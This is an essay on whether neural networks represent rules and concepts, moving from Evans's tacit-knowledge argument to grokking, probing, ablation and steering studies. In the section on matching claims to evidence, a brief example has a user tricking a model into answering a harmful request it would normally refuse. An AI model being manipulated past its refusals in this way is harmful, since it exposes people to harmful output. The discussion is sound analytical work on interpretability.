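Gareth Evans gave an answer in 1981, using a language with only 100 sentences. Each sentence is one of ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on) followed by one of ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on). The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy".

One theory of what the sentences mean has a hundred axioms, one per sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". The other has 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates and one for putting them together. It takes three of them to work out what *Fa* means:

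1. *a* stands for John.
2. *F* is true of something if and only if that thing is bald.
3. A predicate followed by a name is true if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name stands for.

So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The two theories give every sentence the same truth condition, so asking a fluent speaker what the sentences mean won't provide evidence for one over the other.

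Evans suggested looking at how people learn the language and how they lose it. Suppose a learner hears every sentence that contains *a* and every sentence that contains *F*, nineteen in all. She knows that *Ga* means John is happy and that *Fb* means Harry is bald. If she now understands *Gb* and the other eighty sentences she has never heard, she can't have been learning sentences one at a time.

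The two theories also predict different patterns of loss. A speaker who fits the shorter theory has one state for each name and each predicate. Two of these states help explain how she understands any given sentence, and each state is involved in ten sentences. If a stroke destroys the state for *a*, she loses all ten sentences that contain it. A speaker with a hundred separate states could lose *Fa* and keep the other ninety-nine. Patterns of loss are better evidence of how a speaker understands sentences now than patterns of learning are, because someone might work out the meanings from the parts at first and later memorise the results.

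Evans didn't think that such a speaker believes the axioms. Wright (1986) retells Evans's comparison with a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* A person who believes that something is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from the children or feed it to an enemy, depending on what else the person believes and wants, whereas the rat only avoids it. Similarly, a speaker uses knowledge of an axiom only to understand sentences that contain the word the axiom describes. Evans therefore treated this knowledge as a disposition, but unlike Ryle, he took a disposition to be an underlying state that causes the behaviour.

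Martin Davies turned the idea into a general requirement that the causes of a speaker's understanding should have the same structure as the derivations in the theory. The derivations for *Fa* and *Fb* share the axiom about *F*, so a single state, which Davies called a causal common factor, must help explain how the speaker understands both sentences. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes this to be a reply to Quine. Changing a common factor should change everything that depends on it, whereas changing one memorised item should affect only that item.

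Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his requirement. He thought a common factor needs something shared by all the inputs that engage it, and a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding thinks it is enough that the activations are close together. As evidence, she cites work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to rewordings of the question and usually did not affect unrelated facts. But Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the experiment is better evidence that the answers share some cause than that anyone has located it.

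### Wright's doubts

Wright accepts that learning and loss would be important evidence, but he isn't convinced that they favour a theory about meaning. We could keep the hundred axioms and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This covers the same evidence, and the addition doesn't mention what *a* stands for. Wright therefore asks why we should describe the state as knowledge that *a* stands for John.

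He also notices that Evans speaks of twenty states although the theory has twenty-one axioms. Someone with the right dispositions for every name and predicate already understands their combinations, so the last axiom has nothing left to describe. Perhaps, though, a separate mechanism does the combining. In that case a person could stop understanding all hundred sentences at once and still recognise every word, and the last axiom would correspond to a state of its own.

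Another complaint is that Evans's account is circular. On this account, knowing what *a* stands for means being disposed to judge sentences correctly if one also knows the predicates, and knowing a predicate means being disposed to judge them correctly if one also knows the names. Wright concedes that the circle may be harmless if the aim is only to describe what speakers know. He is more struck that philosophers of language had written their theories using hardly any data on how people learn or lose a language, which would be a strange way to work if Evans were right about what these theories describe.

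Wright's own suggestion begins with homing pigeons. To explain how they get home, we might first write a program that takes in what a pigeon can sense and gives out a direction to fly. We would then ask how a physical device could run the program, and finally whether pigeons are such devices. Nobody would say that the pigeon believes the program, and the program's steps needn't match states of the pigeon's brain one to one. This loosens Davies's requirement, but Wright admits that it leaves a large gap because it doesn't explain what it is for a brain to embody a piece of information.

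### Predicting behaviour and storing it in a table

Daniel Dennett requires only a real pattern in behaviour for a representational claim to be true. We find such patterns by taking what he calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have and acts sensibly on them. In his example, a programmer said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. Knowing this helped when playing against the program, although no line of its code contained that instruction.

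In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained why he doesn't regard this as a mere manner of speaking. A picture made of 900 black or white dots might show regular stripes except for nine dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and listing the nine exceptions takes far fewer, since ten bits are enough to locate each exception. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows such a shorter description. Two people may describe the same picture differently, one with a simpler pattern and more exceptions, and both patterns can be real.

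By this standard, the shorter theory of Evans's language describes a real pattern in what speakers do, because its 21 axioms cover a hundred sentences. This holds even for a speaker who has memorised each sentence separately, which is what Evans and Davies wanted to deny.

Ned Block's lookup-table machine, from 1981, is the standard counterexample to the idea that behaving intelligently is enough to be intelligent. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour and store them in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It might converse as well as any person. But the programmers did all the thinking, so Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own.

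A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a lookup table. If a conversation has a hundred words and only ten sensible choices for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So anything we meet that talks this well must be doing something cleverer than looking up the answers. This is a good reason to trust behaviour when the range of behaviour is vast, but it doesn't apply to Evans's language, where a table needs only a hundred rows.

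### Taking a capacity apart

Robert Cummins's account of explanation, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, offers a middle position. It explains a capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities that, when exercised in the right order, amount to the original. For example, we understand how an assembly line can make a car once we see it as a sequence of jobs that each take much less skill. The analysis explains more if the smaller capacities are much simpler than the original and different in kind. Dividing the capacity to understand a hundred sentences into a hundred capacities to understand one sentence each would therefore explain very little.

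Two machines can have the same capacity but need different analyses. Suppose both can multiply 23 by 14. One adds up fourteen 23s. The other multiplies the digits in pairs, as children learn to do on paper, and adds 12, 80, 30 and 200. Both get 322. But if a fault makes the second machine compute 3 × 4 as 13, it will get 323, and it will also make errors in other problems that multiply those digits. The same fault can't occur in the first machine, which never multiplies digits.

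This kind of analysis is more than a summary of right answers. It also requires less than Davies does, because the smaller capacities may belong to the system as a whole rather than to separate parts. For Cummins, the simplest capacities must eventually have a physical explanation. Egan's explanations by mathematical function also begin with a capacity.

Some philosophers give rules an even smaller role inside the system. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes Paul Smolensky's view that a theory of the rules describes an idealised part of what a network does, but the network doesn't do it by embodying the rules. Similarly, Newton's laws describe large objects very well, although the particles in those objects follow quantum mechanics. The paper contrasts this view with models in which one part of the system does embody the rules. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity,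 and the Language of Thought* suggests that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having effects of its own. One of its objections to Davies is that his test puts networks with distributed activations in the same class as lookup tables.

### A network that learns to add

Researchers can now examine systems that change from something like a table to something like a rule. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after ten is one, but with 113 hours instead of 12. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to get nearly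 all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

As with Evans's learner, success on new pairs is evidence from behaviour alone that the network no longer relies on a table of the sums it has seen. To find out what it does instead, Nanda and colleagues studied its weights and activations. They found that it places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113 for some whole number *k*. It then combines the positions of *a* and *b*, in effect using identities from school trigonometry such as

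cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

one for each of five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every term equals 1. With only one value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. With five, an answer that does well on one term usually does badly on others.

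They tested this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. Replacing 433 of its 512 neurons left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, a finer measure of error, by only 3%. The network did worse when any of the five frequencies was removed from the scores, and better when all the others were removed.

The new method had been forming long before the network's answers improved. The network memorised the training pairs during about the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method took shape while the loss on new pairs stayed flat. As training then removed what was left of the memorised solution, the network suddenly began to answer new pairs correctly. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats the network's scores as coming from a memorising part and a general part, so there was no single moment when the network switched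 from the table to the rule.

Nanda and colleagues could follow the change during those 8,000 passes from the network's outputs, although just counting right answers would have missed it. They split the output scores into waves and checked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies the finished network used. They knew which frequencies to check because they had already taken the finished network apart.

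Later researchers disagreed about the method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that small changes to the network led it to add by a different method, which they called the Pizza. They called the method Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock. A Pizza network averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the average. This fails for opposite points, because they average to the centre. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 have the same average as 2 and 8, though their sums differ. Such a network should therefore be less sure of the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. One of their networks had this pattern in its outputs. Once they had isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

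Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one network of each supposed type and compared groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding the two points together. They conclude that the two types use equivalent representations, and that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

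*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more abstract description of what all these networks do. A number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. On this account, the networks do something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of likely numbers, and the right answer is the one all the groups share.

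So looking inside a network doesn't immediately settle which method it uses, partly because people can describe a method in more or less detail, and two networks may share the outline but differ in the steps. Some steps may also remain unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed one stage of the Pizza, which doubles the angle, just by listing its outputs for every input. In Cummins's terms, they had found a simpler capacity inside the network but not yet explained it. The circle itself is better established, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust finding across studies of modular addition.

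These results more directly support the claim that the network represents numbers than the claim that it represents a rule. A point on the circle is a good candidate for a vehicle because it varies with the number, later stages use it, and a misplaced point would make the network answer wrongly. Nothing in the network stands for the rule of addition in the same way. The weights carry out the rule, much as the gears of an adding machine do. The claim that the network represents the rule is plausible if it means that the network's correct answers share a cause that has the right structure, but these experiments don't support it if it means that the network contains something like a written instruction.

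### Two networks that draw the same skull

In modular addition, the memorising network and the general one at least give different answers to new pairs. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give practically identical outputs for every input. Each network takes the position of a point in a picture and gives the colour at that point. Running it on every point produces the complete picture, in this case a skull, so the picture shows everything the network can do.

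The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm bred new ones from the networks that produced them. Nobody had set out to make the skull. Kumar and colleagues then gave a second network the same layout but random weights, and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull picture.

Because the input is just a position, one can draw each neuron's output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and there are neurons for the overall outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy is a patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

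Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights to see how the skull changed. In the Picbreeder network, changing one weight made the mouth wider or narrower, and changing another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a weight nearly always distorted the picture and broke the symmetry. They conclude that the first network "knows" the skull is symmetric and the second doesn't.

A little algebra shows what this could mean. Let *x* be the distance to the right of the centre line, so that points on the left have negative *x*. If a network first computes *x*² and everything later depends on *x* only through that, then its output has the form

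*g*(*x*², *y*),

which is the same for *x* and −*x*. Changing a weight inside *g* changes both sides of the picture together. In a network that works out the two sides separately, they match only because training adjusted each of them to fit the target. The real skull isn't perfectly symmetric, so neither network is quite this simple, but the Picbreeder network is much closer to the first description. Varying a weight does the job of the stroke in Evans's example, by showing which parts of the behaviour depend on the same thing.

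The copy may be just as orderly when examined differently. A neuron is only one axis of the activation space, and other directions might reveal the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely because the patterns are so irregular. They got similar results when they looked at the directions in which activations vary most, and when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. These results make the objection less plausible but don't rule out every other way of dividing up the network. The researchers chose which of the single-weight changes to print, though they published the full set.

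Wright's first doubt also applies here. We can say that the two sides of the skull depend on the same weights without saying that the network represents symmetry. The word "knows" would add more if the network could be wrong about the symmetry of something, but it isn't clear what that thing could be, since the only picture involved is the one the network draws.

The difference between the two networks might still matter for what they could learn next. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to reconstruct the activations of another, and rewarded the other for making its activations easy to reconstruct. This made the internal patterns of a network that draws a butterfly more regular. In a transformer learning to divide modulo 97, it also typically cut the number of training steps before grokking by a factor of about twelve, not counting the computation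 needed to train the reconstructing network. The result is still fairly good evidence that regular activations help a network to generalise, at least when the task is as regular as arithmetic.

### What behaviour can settle

If the claim is only that a system has a capacity, testing its behaviour can settle the claim, sometimes completely. Anyone can check all 12,769 sums or every point of the skull. Knowing how the network works wouldn't make the result more certain.

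Behaviour can also tell us something about a system's method if we look at its mistakes as well as its right answers. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, each time in three out of three trials. A system with a single way of adding should get the same total whatever it is counting. They warn that such mistakes tend to disappear in larger models, and that this wouldn't show that the larger models have a single way of adding, since they might have several that all work.

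When two systems give the same output for every input, as with the two skulls, researchers can tell them apart only by looking inside. Even then, recording internal activity may be less useful than changing it. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be indistinguishable by observation and still respond differently to interventions. Claims about a common cause are claims about what would happen if something inside were different, so researchers usually have to change something to test them.

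With large language models, even a claim about a capacity goes beyond the evidence, because nobody can try every possible input. A claim about causes can help predict what the model will do on untested inputs. We can expect a model to treat a new question about the Eiffel Tower like the old ones if all its answers about the tower depend on the same state, but not if it has memorised each answer separately. Most models probably do some of each. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes them as using simple and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, so we may have to ask separately for each task, and perhaps for different inputs within a task, whether a model represents a rule.

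## Tests for whether a network state represents a concept

Nanda and colleagues could work out how their network adds because it was small and did only one thing. Large language models are much harder to analyze, so researchers often start with a concept chosen in advance, such as being a noun, and train a probe to read it from the activations. If the probe does well on new inputs, the model may represent the concept, but the probe's success alone doesn't establish this.

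Neuroscientists have been tempted to make the same inference. An fMRI scanner records a signal from each of many small blocks of brain, called voxels. If people in the scanner look at stripes that tilt left or right, researchers can train a linear classifier, which works like a linear probe, to tell from the pattern of signals which way the stripes tilted. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the "decoder's dictum", their name for the principle that such success is strong evidence of what the pattern represents.

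The case for it is quite good. If the brain represents the tilt as a pattern of activity, some later part of the brain must be able to read the pattern. Neuroscientists often assume that neurons do this by adding up weighted inputs, much as a linear classifier does. So if the classifier can find the tilt in one step, perhaps a neuron can too. (Researchers distrust nonlinear classifiers here, because a powerful enough one could extract almost anything.)

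Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" too, because they use any difference between the two sets of patterns, whether or not the brain does. Classifiers can decode a stimulus's tilt from the primary visual cortex, V1, even though a typical voxel is too coarse to separate the columns of cells that prefer different tilts. Nobody is sure how, but they may be picking up chance differences in how the voxels sample the columns, or activity at the edges of the stimuli.

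In an experiment on motion by Seymour and colleagues, classifiers scored 86% in V1 and only 65% in V5, the motion area. Anyone who assumed that motion is represented where decoding works best would have picked the wrong area. Failure to decode is also weak evidence that a representation is absent. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode face identity from scans of a macaque brain region, although recordings from single cells show that identity is strongly represented there.

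Interpretability researchers can record every activation exactly, whereas a voxel in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons. But their probes, like decoders trained on brain scans, can pick up any pattern that predicts the concept, and they often have thousands of activations to draw on.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) asks what we should want beyond a good probe. She imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, is judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for the model to represent a word as a verb.

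Harding divides the network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation vector *h*, and the downstream part turns *h* into an output. She then gives three criteria for the activations at that layer to represent a property *Z*:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about *Z*.
2. **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** an activation can be wrong about *Z*.

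The first two are close to Thomson and Piccinini's criteria for neurons. Harding takes all three from existing theories such as Shea's and regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as a definition.

The test for information is a successful probe. For each input, the probe gives a probability to every possible label, such as "noun" and "verb". Its loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the right label, and the probe is successful if its loss on inputs it wasn't trained on is below some threshold. On average the loss can't be lower than *H*(*Z* | *h*), the uncertainty about *Z* that remains once we know *h*. So

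*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − loss.

With two equally likely labels, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. A probe that always assigns 90% probability to the right label has a loss of about 0.15 bits, so the activations must carry at least 0.85 bits about *Z*.

To test for use, the experimenter changes *h* so that it carries less information about *Z* and is otherwise the same, and checks whether the output gets worse. Harding calls this change an ablation. It is a function *a* that has to meet two conditions:

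- *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)) for every successful probe *g* for *Z*. In other words, all these probes become less certain.
- *D*(*g*′(*h*) ‖ *g*′(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0 for every successful probe *g*′ for any other property, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. These probes should go on making the same predictions.

The conditions mention every probe because we don't know how the downstream part reads *Z*. The probes stand in for that part, so Harding counts only those that could plausibly resemble it. For example, we might require them to be linear and no bigger than necessary.

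The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% probability to "is" and 1% to "are". If we ablate the information about whether the subject is singular, the model should move towards 50% for each. If it switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but that is no evidence that it was using the number of the subject.

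To test for misrepresentation, Harding starts with an input that the network gets wrong. The experimenter changes *h* so that the predictions of the probes for *Z* move towards the true label while those of the other probes stay the same. If the output improves in the expected way, *h* was misrepresenting *Z*. In the example, we would push the activations for "waltzes" towards "noun", and BERT should then rate the sentence as more likely to be grammatical. We can also push activations towards a false label. If the explanation is right, pushing a noun's activations towards "verb" in a sentence that BERT accepts should make BERT reject the sentence.

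An intervention might harm the output simply by breaking the network, and without the first criterion we would have no reason to connect the harm with nouns and verbs. The second criterion excludes states that, like tree rings, carry information the system doesn't use. The third lets us explain failures as well as successes, and it separates being wrong about a property from not representing it. If BERT's activations carried no information about parts of speech, BERT couldn't have mistaken "waltzes" for a verb, and we would need another explanation of its error.

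### A colour that makes no difference

A very small network shows why finding information with a probe doesn't establish that the network uses it. Suppose the network takes cards with red or blue dots as input and outputs "more" if there are more than five dots and "fewer" otherwise (no card has exactly five). Its middle layer holds two numbers. The first is the number of dots minus five. The second is 1 if the dots are red and −1 if they are blue. The last stage outputs "more" if the first number is above zero, and doesn't use the second.

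| Card | Activation | Output | Activation with colour erased | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 red dots | (3, 1) | more | (3, 0) | more |
| 8 blue dots | (3, −1) | more | (3, 0) | more |
| 3 red dots | (−2, 1) | fewer | (−2, 0) | fewer |
| 3 blue dots | (−2, −1) | fewer | (−2, 0) | fewer |

Half of the cards are red, whatever the number of dots. A probe that predicts "red" whenever the second number is above zero is always right, so the activation carries the full bit of information about colour. Setting the second number to zero is a perfect ablation, because it reduces the probe to guessing and doesn't affect the first number. The outputs stay the same, so the network doesn't use its information about colour. It also can't misrepresent colour in Harding's sense, because correcting a wrong colour value would never improve an answer.

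If the network's last stage is replaced with one that outputs "red" when the second number is above zero and "blue" otherwise, erasing the colour lowers its accuracy from 100% to 50%. The probe's results are the same for both networks because it uses only the activations, which haven't changed. No probe of that layer, however good, could distinguish the two networks.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar result in BERT when they removed various linguistic properties from its activations. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's performance depended on it.

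### Erasing one property and leaving the rest alone

The colour was easy to erase because it had its own axis. In real networks, researchers have often used iterative nullspace projection. They train a linear probe, remove the part of every activation along the probe's direction, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.

Harding thinks this is only a rough approximation to her ablation, because a nonlinear probe may still be able to read the property afterwards, and because the method can damage other properties whose directions aren't at right angles to the one removed. For example, let *u* and *v* be unit vectors at 60° to each other, and suppose the activation is *u* + *v*. Its component along *v* is 1.5. Removing the component along *u* leaves *v* − 0.5*u*, whose component along *v* is 0.75. If the output then gets worse, we can't tell whether the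 network needed *u* or *v*. Elazar and colleagues partly guarded against this by comparing each removal with the removal of the same number of random directions. Harding suggests searching for a change to the activation that is penalised whenever it disturbs the probes for other properties.

Correlated properties are harder to deal with. If 90% of the cards with more than five dots are red and 90% of the others are blue, a probe that looks only at the first number can get the colour right nine times out of ten. If we accept this probe, erasing the colour it detects will also disrupt the count, and the network will do worse even though its last stage ignores colour. We can address this by testing the network on cards where colour and number vary independently. Such inputs may not always exist, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which property the activations represent.

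The test can also miss a property that the network uses, because later layers may have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation, especially when it is early in the network. Researchers also can't train a probe for every other property. Harding's definitions describe an ideal experiment, and a real one gives better evidence the closer it comes to that ideal.

### How much of the score is the probe's own doing

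A probe's success may not even show that the information is present in the network state, because the probe can learn the task itself. For example, most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that predicts parts of speech could do well by memorising which activations go with which word and that word's usual label.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) checked for memorisation by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels has a selectivity of only five points, so we should be suspicious of its 97%.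 Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger probes with similar accuracy on parts of speech.

The right control depends on what else a probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a paper from November 2026, used probes to distinguish successful from failed states in the step-by-step reasoning of two language models. A probe might do this merely by learning that states at some positions succeed more often. One control therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but made it random which states were labeled successful. Probes were scored on the chance that they rank a successful state above a failed one. On average, the real probes scored higher than these controls by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had found something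 besides position.

Researchers disagree about what selectivity means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, and that we should use the most accurate probe we can find if we want to know how much information the activations carry. This seems right for Harding's first criterion. But a probe that memorises is a poor substitute for the downstream part of the network, which presumably doesn't read parts of speech by memorising a list.

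*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a good score on the control task comes entirely from the probe. Accuracy on that task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so it must depend partly on the activations. Some experiments don't need such a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in words, tests its probes only on words that weren't in the probes' training data, so memorising the training words wouldn't help.

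*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This is reasonable if "encodes" means only that the information is present. The probe for the colour of the dots is selective, because it would do much worse on random labels, but the network still does not use the colour.

### Six grades of claim

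*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six grades of claim about a feature. The survey is about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but the grades apply more widely. The last column of the table applies them to colour in the network that counts dots.

| Grade | What it claims | Colour in the dot-counting network |
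|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder does better with the activations than without them | Yes |
| 2. Accessibility | A given type of decoder recovers the feature's value to a given accuracy | Yes, with a linear decoder |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction from the activations | Yes, if it finds the second axis |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same with a reconstruction in place of the activations | Yes, but it would even if the reconstruction left colour out |
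| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | No |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An account in terms of features predicts the results of changes it wasn't fitted to | Not if the account gives colour a role |

A successful probe supports a claim near the top of the table, but claims near the bottom need interventions. Shi and colleagues warn that meeting one grade doesn't necessarily imply meeting the earlier ones. For example, a decoder may recover a feature's value even though the data don't determine the feature's direction. We learn little from grade 4 about the colour of the dots, because a reconstruction can preserve what the network does while including something that has no effect.

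A low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent, either. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, encodes two features that are each either present or absent. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the best linear decoder accounts for only half of the variation in either feature. But a decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second accounts for about 99%, because it is wrong only when both are present and cancel out.

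In their first grade, "representation" means something much weaker than what most philosophers mean by it, and tree rings would qualify. Harding's criterion of information corresponds roughly to the first two grades, and her criterion of use to the fifth. None of the six refers to error, although an account that met the sixth might predict which mistakes a network makes when its activations are wrong.

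### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a claim about a network should be no stronger than the causal evidence for it. They use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three rungs, and evidence on one rung doesn't by itself justify a claim on the next. Their main example is a model that refuses some requests:

- **Association.** A probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier state might cause both the activations and the refusal.
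- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the change has an effect on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal, because other parts of the network might be able to produce the same effect.
- **Counterfactual.** A user has tricked the model into answering a particular harmful request. We ask whether the model would have refused that request if its activations had been different in some way.

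Successful steering is evidence on the second rung. Joshi and colleagues think it shows that we can control a behaviour. They think we need more evidence before saying that the model represents the concept we named the direction after.

A pilot study compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, but this result depends heavily on how one reads the verbs. The study treated "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, while many machine-learning researchers use it just to say that a probe works. The study acknowledges this and doesn't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

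Early research on whether language models have beliefs claimed more than its evidence supported, and later work supplied some of the missing evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this history. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes generalised badly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built better datasets and intervened on the activations to test whether they affected the output as expected.

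Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable in practice. This matters for Harding, because "BERT would have accepted the sentence if it had represented 'waltzes' as a noun" is a counterfactual about one input. But experimenters can run a network again on exactly the same input with a single activation changed, which nobody can do with a monkey, and see what would have happened under that change. It is much harder to be sure that the change corrected the part of speech of "waltzes" and left the rest of the activation alone.

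### If a state passes every test

If a direction in a language model met all three of Harding's criteria for "noun" in very careful experiments, a realist like Shea would probably say that the model represents nouns. The network would be using information carried by that direction to do what it was trained to do, and errors in that information would explain some of the network's mistakes.

Ramsey, also a realist, might want more, because the firing pin he dismissed as a mere relay does well on the same tests. Its movement carries information about whether someone has pulled the trigger. If we jam it, the rifle doesn't fire when it should. And if the pin jumps forward because someone has dropped the rifle, holding it still would prevent the accident, so by Harding's standard the pin was misrepresenting the trigger. Harding can answer that she never offered her criteria as a complete definition.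 But if relays can pass, a realist needs a further reason to think that the state in the language model isn't a relay, perhaps that the model uses it flexibly in many tasks.

A deflationist like Egan could accept all the results as good evidence about the vehicle and its effects, but she would point out that the experimenter chose both the label "noun" and the task. Harding herself says that her notion of representation is relative to a task, and whether a state counts as mistaken depends on how we score the output. Suppose a model is continuing a blog post by someone who thinks the earth is flat. A state that leads it to write "the earth is flat" is right if the task is to predict the text and wrong if the task is to tell the truth. The realist will reply that training settles which task counts. That is hard to apply to a language model, because developers train it first to predict text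 and later to do other things, and people then give it tasks nobody trained it for. Theories of content address whether anything else could fix the content.

A state that passed these tests would be a problem for eliminativists who expect no internal state to play the role of a representation, since it would do much of what realists say representations do. It would not answer Hutto and Myin's objection. They would say that the tests measure only correlations and effects, and that "the state misrepresents the word" is a long way of saying that changing the state improved the score. Failure would be more informative, since Harding allows that if careful experiments never found a state that passed, talk of what models represent might be entirely misleading, and we should explain models only by their raw numbers or by which outputs follow which inputs.

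## What changing a network's internal states shows

The states of neural networks look like strong candidates for being real by Hacking's standard. An electrode in a monkey's brain excites many neighbouring cells, whereas an experimenter can set any activation in a network to any value without changing the others in that layer. This control does not by itself show that concepts are better established in networks than in brains, because researchers can have complete access to a system without understanding it. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* makes this point about language models, whose components can all be inspected even though the principles by which they work together remain unclear.

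### Board positions, bridges and state capitals

In an early case from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which two players place discs and flip each other's. Probes could read from the network's activations which squares held which colour. The researchers then changed the activations until the probes' output showed a flipped disc, and the network predicted moves that were mostly legal on the altered board. In 2024, Anthropic amplified a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that normally responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to produce text saying that it was the bridge.

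The bridge experiment mainly shows that strongly amplifying one internal state makes a model talk about one thing. It is more informative to change an internal state linked to something the model never mentions and see whether its answer changes to match. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025) reports an experiment of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might just have associated Dallas with Austin.

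The researchers used a second network, trained to rewrite activations in terms of learned features, to find features connected with Texas. When they replaced these with features connected with California, the answer became "Sacramento". Features connected with the Byzantine Empire changed it to "Constantinople", although places that weren't American states sometimes required a stronger intervention. So the model did use Texas as an intermediate step. It also seemed to have a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and both routes contributed to the answer.

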